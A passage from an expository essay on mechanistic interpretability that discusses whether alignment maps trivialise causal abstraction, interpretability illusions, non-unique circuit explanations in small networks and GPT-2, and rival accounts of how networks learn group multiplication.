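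3. *Output-surjectivity.* For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie. Language models can violate this in theory, because a model may be unable to rank certain words first, but earlier work suggests that they rarely do.
4. *Enough room in the right order.* The network has a neuron for every variable, arranged so that earlier variables get earlier neurons, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
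5. *Competence.* The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. As an example, consider the rule that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, which gives the same answers as the pairwise rule, and a network that solves the task and preserves all four input values in its layers. Each input can be numbered by reading its values as a binary number, so 0, 1, 0, 1 is 5 and 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13. We can then define φ so that *every* coordinate contains the input's number. The activations for input 13 become (13, 13, 13, …), and any variable of any algorithm can be worked out from a single coordinate. This is possible because of input-injectivity, which means that each input has its own activations.

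If we reserve the first coordinate for the variable "x₁ = x₃" and copy it from input 5 into a run on input 13, we get (5, 13, 13, …). No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it stands for when we define φ. Under the proposed algorithm, the answer should be yes, because x₁ = x₃ holds in input 5 and x₂ = x₄ holds in input 13. We therefore define φ so that its inverse sends the mixture to activations that make the network answer yes. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist, and because small changes to them don't change the answer, there are enough for every mixture to get its own. Competence ensures the right answer in runs without an intervention.

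The network contributes little here beyond preserving its input and being able to give either answer. Whoever defines φ has to work out the algorithm's answer for every mixture and encode it in the map. Yet the result satisfies the causal and counterfactual conditions that were meant to rule out the claim that rocks run programs. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

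The theorem doesn't cover the hand-built XNOR network, because that network violates input-injectivity. Its first layer discards whether x₁ equals x₃, and no φ can recover that information. Losing information can therefore rule out an algorithm, however flexible the map. This doesn't help rule out algorithms in large networks that preserve nearly everything about their input.

### Perfect scores from random networks

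An existence proof doesn't establish whether a search would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. An identity map uses the neurons as they are, a linear map rotates or reflects the space of activations, and a non-linear map is a small neural network that can be run backwards. They made the non-linear maps more powerful by adding layers or making the layers wider.

One set of experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second name in the sentence, then outputs the other name. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 50%. The two smallest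 models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately than before it.

These random models violate the theorem's competence assumption, so the theorem doesn't predict the result. The maps probably learned the task. IIA is measured on runs with swapped coordinates, where the inverse of φ can turn the mixture into whatever activations produce the right name. The learning curves fit this explanation, since IIA often stayed low for a long time and then jumped.

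The other main experiments used the equality task with four-number vectors in place of bits, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. On random networks, the most powerful maps exceeded 80% IIA. On trained networks, linear maps found the variables for the two comparisons easily in early layers and much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network computes them. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps, which achieved nearly perfect IIA in all three.

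Some searches failed. For an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of x₁, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. A non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but couldn't get above 55% when there were 1.28 million, because it was too small to memorise that many. Sutter and colleagues also found no good map for one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, although that copy had learned the indirect-object task. They suspect that they hadn't tuned the search well enough. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence that a network *doesn't* implement an algorithm.

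Training did change how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. So something about the network changes as it learns the task, and IIA with an unrestricted map can't detect that change.

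### Attempts to rule out the trivial maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already did. One argument for this is that later layers can easily read out information stored linearly, so a linear map is more likely to find what the network uses. The restriction also gives the intuitive result for the algorithm with D₁ and D₂, since no linear map can compute B₂ = 1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2D₁D₂, which includes the product of D₁ and D₂.

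Sutter and colleagues ran a good test of the remedy on networks they had trained to implement a known algorithm. The networks computed "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm first computes "p and q" and "q and r". A second algorithm gives the same answers but first computes q and "p or r". With linear maps, the first algorithm scored about 100% IIA and the second about 75% in the network trained on the first. In the network trained on the second, the second scored about 100% and the first about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had nearly perfect scores in both networks.

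This is the best evidence that a restriction can pick out the right algorithm from two serious candidates. But Sutter and colleagues had trained each variable into its own set of neurons, where linear maps, and even identity maps, were bound to work. The restriction would look much worse if a network stored a variable non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found such a case in 2024, in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the position. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers mostly search with linear maps and might well miss one.

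Linear maps can also find the wrong thing. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for, and reports experiments in which this happened. More expressive maps made it easier. In one grammar task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable might still be in the network, stored in a way the map can't reach. Even a correct algorithm may fit the network in several places, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given pair of models isn't unique. Restricting maps to linear ones therefore rules out the theorem's construction but doesn't guarantee a single answer. The answer it favours depends on an assumption about how networks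 store information, and researchers can't use the same experiment to test that assumption.

Another remedy is to permit complex maps but penalise their complexity. Interpretability researchers have had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property for itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say that nobody settled the debate.

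For alignment maps, the results over the course of training support some penalty for complexity, since the complexity needed fell as the model learned. The difficulty is deciding how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Suppose one algorithm gets 90% IIA with a linear map and a rival gets 100% with a two-layer map. Which one scores better depends on how heavily each layer is penalised, and nothing in the network determines that. A penalty can also count against a correct description. In one network trained on the task with p, q and r, the IIA of simple maps for the first algorithm rose early in training and later fell in the last two layers, while non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have kept the algorithm but started storing its variables in a more complicated way. If this hypothesis is right, the penalty on the correct description grew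 during training.

The third option is to require that a map work on new inputs. In their main indirect-object experiments, Sutter and colleagues kept the training and test sentences separate, but the same names appeared in both. When they tested on new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore removes the most embarrassing result, the non-linear map's success on the random model, without assuming linear storage.

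But a test of generalisation doesn't separate serious rivals. In the experiments with p, q and r, the test vectors were also new, and both the planted algorithm and its rival still scored nearly perfectly under non-linear maps. How much such a test rules out depends on how far the new inputs are from the old ones. The new sentences with familiar names and the new random vectors were both too close to the old inputs, so the first failed to expose a random model and the second failed to expose a wrong algorithm.

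Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits, because each translation tells a researcher, at least in principle, how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But most of these algorithms lack explanatory value. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ explains this ability, we can predict that she will also manage with arrows, provided that she can tell up from down. A translation made to fit the old cases gives no basis for that prediction. As evidence that good descriptions help, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

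This answer suits a pragmatist because it makes implementation an easy condition to meet and judges explanations by their predictions. But Geiger and colleagues also expect predictions to hold up only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". A realist would say that the original question was whether they do, and that the permissive definition only moves this question from what counts as implementation to what makes predictions hold up.

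### Control through dormant pathways

A direction in activation space can be linear, work on new inputs, and still play no part in how the network normally produces its answer. The debate about dormant pathways, which Sutter and colleagues summarise, concerns such cases. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions" in subspace patching, which copies only the part of the activations that lies along chosen directions.

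An invented example with two numbers, u and d, shows how such an illusion arises. Suppose u is +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the network uses u. Later parts do use d, which pushes the answer strongly towards "Mary" when positive and "John" when negative. On all ordinary sentences, d is 0 and the network gets its answer by some other route. A researcher then patches the direction that combines u and d equally, copying the sum u + d from the "Mary" run into the "John" run and leaving the difference u − d unchanged. In the "John" run, u = −1 and d = 0, so the sum and the difference are both −1. In the "Mary" run, the sum is +1. After the patch, the sum is +1 and the difference is −1, so u = 0 and d = 1. The network now answers "Mary" through a pathway that was inactive before the patch.

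The patch works equally well in the other direction, so IIA would be 100%. It would stay at 100% for new names as long as u still tracked the answer. Neither restricting the maps to linear ones nor testing on new sentences would expose the error.

Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a patch rather than from a basic flaw in the method. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality, a point Jørgensen and colleagues also made in 2025. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the warning and the reply.) The invented example supports the point about definitions, because changing the direction changes the network's answer even though the network doesn't use that direction to produce its answer. A high IIA supports only the claim that changing the direction changes the answer.

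One could require a patch to produce only activations that the network reaches without intervention. The patch in the example would fail, because no sentence gives u = 0 and d = 1. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof would also fail, because it sends every mixture to activations that no input produces. The hand-built XNOR network would pass, since copying the first pair's neurons from 1, 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 0, 1 gives the first-layer activations of the input 1, 0, 0, 1. This requirement is probably too strict for language models. Copying one head's output from one sentence into another can easily create a combination that no sentence produces, even if the researcher is right about what the head does. Researchers also cannot run a model on every possible sentence, so a pathway that is dormant throughout an experiment may be used regularly on other sentences.

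## Whether only one explanation fits

Two different explanations of a network might both get a perfect score, even if researchers agree on which alignment maps to permit, which interventions to run and how to score the results. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its parameters uniquely. For example, someone who can measure only the sum of two numbers can never recover the numbers themselves, however often they measure. Méloux and colleagues likewise call explanations of a behaviour identifiable if exactly one of them meets the chosen criteria, leaving aside differences that everyone agrees to ignore.

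Researchers rarely state the assumption that only one explanation fits, but they often write as if it were true. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases like "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from well-known papers. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the possibility that several explanations fit as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

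Explanations at different levels, or for different goals, can coexist. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification. They call two such explanations incompatible if the explanations name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In both cases, the two give different causal paths from input to output.

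### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues built networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network needs intermediate results to compute this, such as "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", so an explanation has to identify which logic gates the hidden neurons implement.

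Starting from the location, the search had two steps:

1. List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, delete the rest of the network, and run what is left. A circuit is perfect if it gives the network's answer on all the test data. There were 85 perfect circuits.
2. Label every neuron in a perfect circuit with a logic gate. This means choosing a cut-off that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and checking that the gate turns the labels of the neurons feeding into it into the right label. The circuits had 535.8 complete labellings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

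Starting from the algorithm, Méloux and colleagues tried only two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates. They looked for neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%, and left out any mapping that was just a narrower version of another. They still found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. So whether the search started with the algorithm or its location, neither was unique.

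They then trained many more networks on various gates. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. The figures for labelled circuits are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits containing more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and under 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

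Training a network on more tasks reduced the ambiguity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute several gates at once, the counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and didn't change significantly after that. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. The result offers some hope for language models, which perform many tasks, but they are also very wide, and greater width raised the counts.

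To address the objection that these networks are toys, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They separated its last layers, which have three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and fed them the activations that the earlier layers produced for real images. They found 3,209 valid circuits in this part. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit, and none otherwise.

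A circuit that includes all of the earlier layers meets the condition, because those layers reproduce their own output. The condition therefore matters only to someone who requires a circuit to leave out part of those layers. A bigger weakness is that the part of the network that could be enumerated is about as small as the XOR networks. The experiment shows that the ambiguity persists with realistic data, but gives little evidence about whether it persists at larger scale.

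### Where the large numbers come from

Méloux and colleagues print all 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network. One neuron in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) when the cut-off is −0.003, and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) when the cut-off is 0.321. Both labels fit because the neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 1, intermediate when one is, and high when neither is. The activation roughly tracks how many inputs are 1, and a label with only two values loses part of that information.

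The circuit's other first-layer neuron can also be read as either gate. One labelling therefore makes the left neuron NAND and the right neuron NOR, and another swaps them. Under both labellings, the circuit computes XOR by the same formula, "NAND is 1 and NOR is 0".

Some of the other labellings differ only in cases that never arise. For example, a neuron in the next layer is "not NAND" in one labelling and "neither NAND nor NOR" in another. These differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0 at the same time.

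The labelling test uses only ordinary runs, but an interchange intervention can rule out labellings that this test accepts. For example, we can run the circuit on 1, 1 but copy in the left neuron's activation from a run on 0, 0. If the left neuron computes NAND, then NAND becomes 1, NOR stays 0, and the output should be 1. If it computes NOR, then NOR becomes 1, NAND stays 0, and the output should be 0. The circuit can't produce both outputs, so at least one labelling is wrong. Many of the 910,000 explanations would probably fail a test like this.

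The perfect mappings have already passed such tests, but some are effectively duplicates. In the network with the 24 labellings, four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. Two of the four use the same distinctions in the same neurons and differ only in which side of a distinction is labelled 1, so the counts overstate how many explanations really disagree. Identifiability, however, depends only on whether more than one explanation is left, and in this network "at least one input is 1" could be located in either of two neurons with perfect IIA.

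### Two units that do the same job

A network can also compute the same thing twice. For example, two hidden units, a and b, can both copy an input x that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an equivalent network.

If we ablate b by setting it to 0, the sum is just a, and the output still equals x on both inputs. So the circuit {a} is perfect, and by the same reasoning so is {b}. The circuit {a, b} is also perfect because it leaves nothing out. But neither unit is necessary, because the output stays correct when only one of them is set to 0, which is the simplest form of overdetermination.

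The search for perfect circuits tested only sufficiency, and one could fairly object that a circuit ought to be necessary too. But that requirement needs careful wording. If each unit in a circuit has to be necessary, then a and b both fail, and nothing is left to explain the output. If removing the whole circuit has to destroy the behaviour, {a} and {b} fail while {a, b} passes, which is the sensible result. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation should give causal grounds for whatever it excludes.

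The choice of ablation matters here too. Suppose we replace b with its value on the opposite input instead of 0. When x is 0, b becomes 1 and the output is wrongly 1, so {a} is no longer perfect. Either unit can switch the output on, so the output is off only when both are off. Setting units to 0 doesn't reveal this because 0 means "off" in this network.

Further interventions separate the three circuits. In the table, each circuit's prediction comes from running it with any unit outside it fixed at 0.

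| x | Intervention | Network's output | {a} predicts | {b} predicts | {a, b} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set a to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set a to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set b to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set b to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {a, b} gets every row right. When x is 0, setting a to 1 turns the output on, so a is connected to the output. When x is 1, setting a to 0 has no effect, but setting both units to 0 turns the output off, which shows that b kept the output on when only a was set to 0.

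The whole table is consistent with this network having two mechanisms, if we count pathways, or one redundant mechanism, if we count rules ("fire if at least one copy is on"). Both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention listed. The table does rule out the claim that the network computes its output from a *alone*, which a researcher who had found {a} and stopped there might well have made.

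Suppose instead that b were a backup that stayed at 0 on ordinary runs and copied x only after someone had disabled a, much as Wang and colleagues' backup name movers took over from the ablated heads. Setting a to 0 would again leave the output unchanged. But recording b on an ordinary run would distinguish the backup from a redundant copy, which would be active all along. We would then have good reason to say that a is responsible for the output on ordinary runs.

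### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons* gives a general definition of identifiability. The questions that a researcher wants answered (the queries, each with a weight), the permitted explanations and the error measure together make up an interpretability task. One query about the two-unit network is "what is the output if x is 0 and a is set to 1?" The score of an explanation e is its average error

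L(e) = E[ D(q(N), S(e, q)) ]

where q(N) is the network's true answer to query q, S(e, q) is the answer that e gives, D measures how far apart they are, and E averages over the queries according to their weights. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest L, up to whatever symmetries the researcher accepted in advance.

In the two-unit network, the permitted explanations are the empty circuit, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. If the queries cover only ordinary runs, three of the four have no error, so the task isn't identifiable. If the queries also cover setting a or b to 0 or 1, only {a, b} has no error, so the task is identifiable. The network is the same in both cases, so we can't say whether a network's mechanism is identifiable without also specifying the task.

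More queries can only shrink the set of exact fits. An exact fit has to answer every query correctly, so each added query can eliminate some candidates but can't bring back one that has already failed. A wider class of explanations can only enlarge the set, because the old exact fits are still there and new ones may join them. Suppose we let explanations of the two-unit network state a rule as well as a set of units. "Fire if a + b is at least 1" and "fire if the larger of a and b is 1" now both fit every row of the table. A new query, setting both units to 0.5, separates them. The sum is 1, so the network fires, and the rule about the larger unit is wrong. (The theorem that any algorithm fits almost any network shows how bad this gets when the class includes unrestricted alignment maps.)

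Both results concern exact fits, and real circuits almost never fit exactly. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.1 on a query and a rival has 0.2, so the first fits better. If we add a second query with equal weight, on which their errors are 0.3 and 0.2, both average 0.2. An extra query can therefore create a tie between imperfect explanations. Widening the class of candidate explanations can also break a tie, by admitting one that fits better than all the others. Adding queries is still good advice, but it isn't guaranteed to narrow down the best explanations when every candidate is somewhat wrong.

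*The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers who can't distinguish between several explanations report all of them, not just the one their method happened to return. For the two-unit network without interventions, this would mean reporting that either pathway suffices. A realist has as much reason to follow this advice as a pragmatist, because someone who believes a network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

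### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by picking the simplest, and interpretability researchers could do the same. This would help with some of the XOR labellings. One of the 24 amounts to the formula

not (NAND implies NOR)

and another to

not ((NAND or NOR) implies (NAND implies NOR))

The longer formula says the same thing with an unnecessary step, since NAND is always 1 when NOR is. Few people would miss it.

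But we can't use simplicity to choose between the labelling that makes the left neuron NAND and the one that makes the right neuron NAND, because both use the same formula. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

In the two-unit network, {a} and {b} are equally small, and swapping the units leaves the network unchanged. *The Dead Salmons* points out that no preference that treats the two units alike can choose between {a} and {b}. A preference for small circuits also favours both over {a, b}, the only candidate that gets every intervention right. Simplicity can be a reasonable way to choose among explanations that have passed every available test, but using it earlier throws away redundancy that the network really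 has.

Real networks are rarely this symmetrical, and in some of them the smallest explanation is unique. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied six models with GPT-2 small's architecture on the Mary-and-John task. They replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word with those from a sentence with a different answer, and called the set sufficient if the model then preferred the new answer more than 90% of the time. In each of the five models that differed only in random seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient, and no single head was. The sixth model, GPT-2 small itself, needed three heads.

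This is the best evidence against the idea that every reasonable criterion will leave many explanations that fit. It is evidence only about location, since identifying a pair of heads doesn't identify the algorithm they implement. Larger sets of heads may also suffice, so the pair is unique only as the smallest sufficient set. The size of that set also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

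### Evidence from language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, answer the objection about toy models most directly. They searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that can do the Mary-and-John task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's connections. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500, and both choose the right name 100% of the time. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either subgraph. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

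Chen and colleagues also tested necessity. Removing either subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. This strengthens the case, but it also shows that the subgraphs aren't like units a and b, where b still works after a is removed. Removing the first subgraph from GPT-2 leaves over 90% of the second in place, yet the model fails. Either the few shared connections are crucial, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

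Other results in the same paper point to the shared connections. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times and found 11 connections common to all the subgraphs. With these 11 alone, the model chose the right name over 90% of the time, and with just three of them, 86.7%. When the search was barred from using those three, it found no subgraph with accuracy above 80%. This looks very much like a common core. Chen and colleagues deny that there is one, because removing any *one* of the three barely affects the full model (accuracy stays at 99.8% or more), and because the search could avoid all three once they split the task by the order of the names. But removing any two cuts accuracy to about 31%, and splitting the task changes the behaviour that needs explaining. Their results refute the idea of a single list of indispensable connections, but they don't show that the model has several independent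 ways of doing the task.

The overlap also depended on what the circuits had to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues rewarded circuits for matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When they rewarded circuits only for choosing the right name, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. One would expect this if fewer circuits can meet a stricter requirement, although none of these circuits fits exactly.

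Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret similar findings in the opposite way, although Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using words grouped by frequency. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But a circuit extracted from one group of words generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples from one redundant mechanism.

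To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests detected the difference. So for this copying task, "one redundant mechanism" is the better supported description at the level of connections between heads and MLPs. The researchers didn't look for differences between features inside a component.

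Some overdetermination may come simply from addition. In the two-unit network, if the output needed a sum of 2 instead of 1, both units would be necessary and only {a, b} would be perfect. The redundancy depends on how far the sum exceeds the threshold. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured something comparable in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. He asked two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. He then copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and tested all 4,096 subsets to see which made the model prefer "Simba".

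In 28 cases the full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so when the preference is weak, two separate subsets can each have a large enough total effect to change the answer. It would be odd to call them two mechanisms. The subsets are also sufficient only to change an answer, and producing the right one requires much more.

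### The comparison with physics

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is achievable, and compare interpretability with classical mechanics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a moving body with different basic quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. Philosophers use the term contrastive underdetermination when the evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. If physicists can accept this, perhaps interpretability researchers can accept more than one explanation of a network.

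The comparison fits only some of the cases. A physicist can usually translate a Lagrangian description into a Hamiltonian one and back, and no experiment will ever favour either. But {a} and {b} make different predictions about what happens when someone sets a to 1, and so do the two labellings of the XOR circuit. These explanations are tied because nobody has run the deciding experiment, which anyone with the network's weights could do. Some ties may still remain. In a large model the redundant pathways may differ from one input to another, and *The Dead Salmons* accepts that researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations.

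### When the search is too hard

Even if only one circuit fits, a researcher may fail to find it because the search is too hard. GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections have 2^32,500 subsets, a number with almost 9,800 digits, so nobody can check them all. That alone doesn't prove the problem is hard, since a navigation program finds the shortest route without trying every route. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if there is probably no such shortcut, so that the time needed quickly becomes impractical as the problem gets bigger. Méloux and colleagues cite two papers by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, including *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), for the view that many questions about circuits are intractable.

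Intractability and non-uniqueness are independent. A combination lock may take years to open even though it has exactly one solution, while anyone can find the two-unit network's three perfect circuits in a minute. Better algorithms or faster computers might help with the lock, but they won't make {a} more correct than {b}. A new intervention that rules out {a} and {b} doesn't shorten a search through 2^32,500 candidates.

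The two problems are easy to confuse in practice because researchers use shortcuts that return only one circuit. If two runs return different circuits, both may be equally good, or the search may have missed a better one. Discovered circuits also vary for statistical reasons. If every run returns the same circuit, the method may just tend to search in the same place. Chen and colleagues found an example in ACDC, a widely used search method that goes through a network's connections in a fixed order and removes those that matter little. With the same settings, ACDC returns much the same circuit every time, but it returned substantially different ones when they changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer.

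Showing that some set of at most k heads is sufficient can take far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. The first claim needs only one example, found by any method. In seven larger language models, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims of this kind, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, they had to rule out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. The number of sets grows steeply with their size, so the same check for sets of ten heads would be infeasible without a shortcut. Most published circuits come with evidence that they are sufficient, but showing that a circuit is the only one of its size also requires ruling out every other set of that size.

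## When two descriptions are rivals and when they are equivalent

Two research groups can publish very different descriptions of a network without disagreeing about it. They may have used different vocabularies for the same thing, or one group may have gone into more detail. Researchers should check for this before they design an experiment to decide between the descriptions, because no experiment can settle a difference of vocabulary. Méloux and colleagues' definition of incompatible explanations assumes that we can already tell when two algorithms are different, so it doesn't help with this check.

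### A test for pairs of descriptions

We can compare descriptions by what they imply about a network's activations and outputs, with and without interventions. Each description has to specify which parts of the network it covers, since otherwise a flexible alignment map could make it fit almost anything. Then there are four questions to ask, in this order:

1. *Do they describe the same network?* If not, they can't contradict each other, and the networks may simply have learned different mechanisms. A coarser description might still fit both.
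2. *Do they predict different results for any intervention?* If so, they are rivals, like the circuits {a} and {b} in the two-unit network, and running that intervention will count against at least one of them.
3. *Does each imply everything that the other does?* If so, they have the same content in other words, like "this neuron is on for odd numbers and off for even ones" and "this neuron's output is the number's remainder after division by 2".
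4. *Does only one imply the other?* If so, they describe the same mechanism at different grain. In the hand-built XNOR network, the outputs of the first two neurons imply whether the first pair matches, but not the other way round.

For some pairs of descriptions, the answer to the last three questions is "no". These descriptions are compatible, but each covers something the other leaves out, so the obvious next step is to combine them. Without a proof, a "no" to the second question is provisional, because an intervention that nobody has thought of may distinguish the two descriptions.

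### Two explanations of group multiplication

A group is, roughly, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone. The ways of shuffling a row of cups form a group, where "multiplying" two shuffles means doing one after the other. Three cups can be shuffled in 6 ways and five cups in 120. Several researchers have trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles of five objects and output the combined shuffle.

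Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory. A representation, written ρ, assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. For three cups, we can number the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3 and let each shuffle move the corners as it moves the cups. This rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes each such movement. To combine shuffles a and b, a network would:

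1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), where ab means "first b, then a".
3. For each candidate answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c, and use it as the logit.

If c is right, the combined matrix leaves the triangle where it was and its trace is 2. The trace is 0 if c is wrong by a swap of two corners and −1 if it is wrong by a rotation, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

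Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and came to a different conclusion. A coset is a block of operations within a group, for example all the shuffles that move the cup in position 1 to position 3. Suppose a neuron detects whether ab belongs to this block. The shuffle b moves the cup from position 1 to some position, and the cup ends up in position 3 only if a moves *that* position to 3. The neuron adds two numbers:

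| Position | Input from a, if a moves this position to 3 | Input from b, if b moves 1 to this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |

If b moves the cup to position 2 and a moves position 2 to 3, the sum is 0 and the neuron stays off. If a moves position 1 to 3 instead, the sum is 1 and the neuron turns on. The neuron outputs 0 for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. When either neuron is on, the cup has not gone from 1 to 3, and the active neuron lowers the logits of all the shuffles that would have moved it from 1 to 3. There are nine such blocks, one for each pair of positions, and the right answer is the only shuffle whose logit none of them lowers.

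### What separated the two accounts

Both groups had impressive evidence. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, and the other records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The researchers could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost perfectly. When they removed the directions that carry the four-dimensional matrices, the network did worse than random guessing.

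Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. For over 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the shuffles into cosets reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted an explanation based on cosets equally well. For instance, the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts how many cosets ab and c share. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the even-or-odd representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

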